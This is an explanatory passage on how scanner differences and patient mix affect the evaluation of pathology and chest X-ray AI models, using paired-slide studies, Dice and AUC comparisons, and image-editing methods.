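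Ryu and colleagues, at the company Lunit, scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut out ten regions from each slide, which gave 2,400 images of 480 pieces of tissue. Their model outlines cancer and the tissue around it. For each of the ten pairs of scanners, they compared the model's outlines of the same tissue using the *Dice score*. This is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas, given here as a percentage, so identical outlines score 100. The average score was 84.9, and the lowest for any pair of scanners was 75.6.

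These scores measure how closely two outlines agree, not how accurate they are. Two outlines can agree and both be wrong, or disagree and be equally close to the truth. Ryu and colleagues measured accuracy on separate images with manual outlines, where the model's Dice score was 80.0.

The study also shows that differences between patients can hide a scanner's effect. The five scanners overlapped considerably when the researchers plotted the colours and features of all the images without using the pairing. When they instead plotted how each image differed from a reference scanner's image of the same tissue, the scanners were easy to tell apart by features and mostly so by colour.

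Pairing makes estimates of performance more precise for the same reason. Suppose a model raises false alarms on 100 of 1,000 healthy slides with one scanner and on 130 of 1,000 with another. If the two sets of slides came from different patients, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be 1.4 points. If both scanners were used on the same slides, and 90 of those slides caused a false alarm with both, it would be 0.7 points.

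Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners. They tested models that predict from the image whether a tumour has a mutation in EGFR, a gene that matters for treatment. With five encoders, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the six predictions by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio averaged between 0.32 and 0.45.

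The ratio is hard to interpret clinically. The predictions are log-odds, which are zero at a probability of 50%, so a specimen near that point can have a huge ratio even if its predictions barely differ between scanners. The number of patients who change from positive to negative when the scanner changes would be easier to interpret.

Thiringer and colleagues' study, from the Karolinska Institute, is the closest parallel to the performance gaps in medical AI evaluations. The team scanned slides from 384 breast cancer patients at one Stockholm hospital, using the same five machines for every slide, and tested 14 encoders on predicting tumour grade and three standard biomarkers. The AUC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, and none of the encoders was reliably robust. A hospital that kept its threshold after buying a new scanner could therefore see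 its false positive rate change while the AUC stayed the same. The same pattern appeared between race groups in chest X-rays, but in this study the patients were identical across the groups being compared.

Two details of the study are worth copying. Two of the five scanners are the same model, so the difference between them shows how much variation to expect without a change of scanner type. The researchers also kept blurry parts of the test images, because the blur filter removed different parts on different scanners. Using the filter would have tested the model on different tissue from the same slide, so the comparison would no longer have been paired.

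Scanners can also confound comparisons of patients. Carloni and colleagues report that Hamamatsu scanners dominate in Asia, while Leica and Philips lead in America. If an evaluator pooled slides from both continents and compared ethnic groups, a difference caused by the scanners could be mistaken for a difference between patients.

### Separating the scanner from the slides

A scanner effect in 384 patients from Stockholm does not reveal how much of the accuracy loss between the Camelyon17 hospitals came from scanners. To find out, two hospitals could exchange slides. The invented figures below are for a model trained at hospital A:

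| | A's scanner | B's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| A's slides | 92% | 86% |
| B's slides | 84% | 74% |

The total loss is 18 points. The change of scanner accounts for 6 points on A's slides and 10 on B's, and the change of slides accounts for the other 12 or 8. As with Kitagawa's weights, the split depends on the order in which the two are changed. The two mixed cells are real measurements of the kind of hybrid population that Zhang and colleagues had to imitate by reweighting.

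After the exchange, the slides still differ in both staining and patient mix. To separate the two, a laboratory has to prepare the same tissue with different stains. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses such images, aligned so that each of 16,278 locations has a matching image for every combination of stain and scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also trains on tissue matched across stains and scanners. Since a laboratory normally stains a slice only once, such comparisons tend to rely on neighbouring slices, which contain slightly different cells.

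*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* plotted the features of 225 pieces of one slide and found that changing the scanner seemed to move them all by about the same amount in the same direction. This would help explain Thiringer and colleagues' result, because a constant shift in the features leaves a linear classifier's AUC unchanged. But one slide is weak evidence, and the models in the Stockholm study were not simply linear.

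### Edited images

An evaluator can edit an image to change one feature and see whether the model's prediction changes. Each patient then serves as their own comparison, as with the slides. Editing allows this comparison for features such as sex and age, which an evaluator can't vary between scans of the same patient. It also avoids repeating a chest X-ray just to test a model, which would expose the patient to extra radiation.

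Ryu and colleagues trained their model to give the same answer for an image and an edited copy. The edits were simple, either altering the image's colours or taking its coarse light and colour patterns from another image. With the second type of edit, average agreement between real scanners rose from 84.9 to 90.3, agreement for the worst pair from 75.6 to 85.4, and accuracy on the separate images from 80.0 to 82.1. The edits evidently resembled real scanner differences closely enough to be useful in training, but they might not give a correct estimate of a scanner's effect in an evaluation.

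Even a colour edit can change more than the scanner's contribution. In the usual stain, cell nuclei are blue and the surrounding tissue is pink, so an area crowded with cancer cells tends to look bluer. An edit that gives every image the same average colour may remove some of that difference along with the scanner's tint.

Edits for age, sex or race are riskier because no simple rule describes what to change. A generative model that makes X-rays look older has to be trained on real X-rays of older people, who are also more likely to have pacemakers, enlarged hearts and images taken at the bedside. Suppose it adds a pacemaker to 30 of every 100 images, which changes u along with s in the formula. If pacemakers raise the tested model's false positive rate by 40 points, the overall rate will rise by 12 points even if no other sign of age affects the model's output. An evaluator who meant to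 change only the appearance of the bones would wrongly attribute the rise to them.

Edits can also alter the visible signs of disease. If software removes a chest drain and fills the space with healthy-looking lung, it may erase the edge of a pneumothorax, and a lower pneumothorax score would then be correct. Radiologists who do not know which images are edited could check whether the diagnosis, severity and devices have stayed the same. The evaluator should also run images through the software with no edit specified, because editing may leave traces that people cannot see but that affect the model's output.

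Where real pairs of images exist, as they can for scanners but not for age or race, they allow a stricter test. An evaluator could edit an image from one scanner to look like another scanner's, then compare the change in the prediction with the change when the same slide is actually scanned on the other scanner.

A model that barely reacts to an edit may still perform poorly. When Ryu and colleagues put too much weight on consistency during training, agreement between scanners kept rising but accuracy fell, because the model could be consistent by giving answers that hardly depended on the image.
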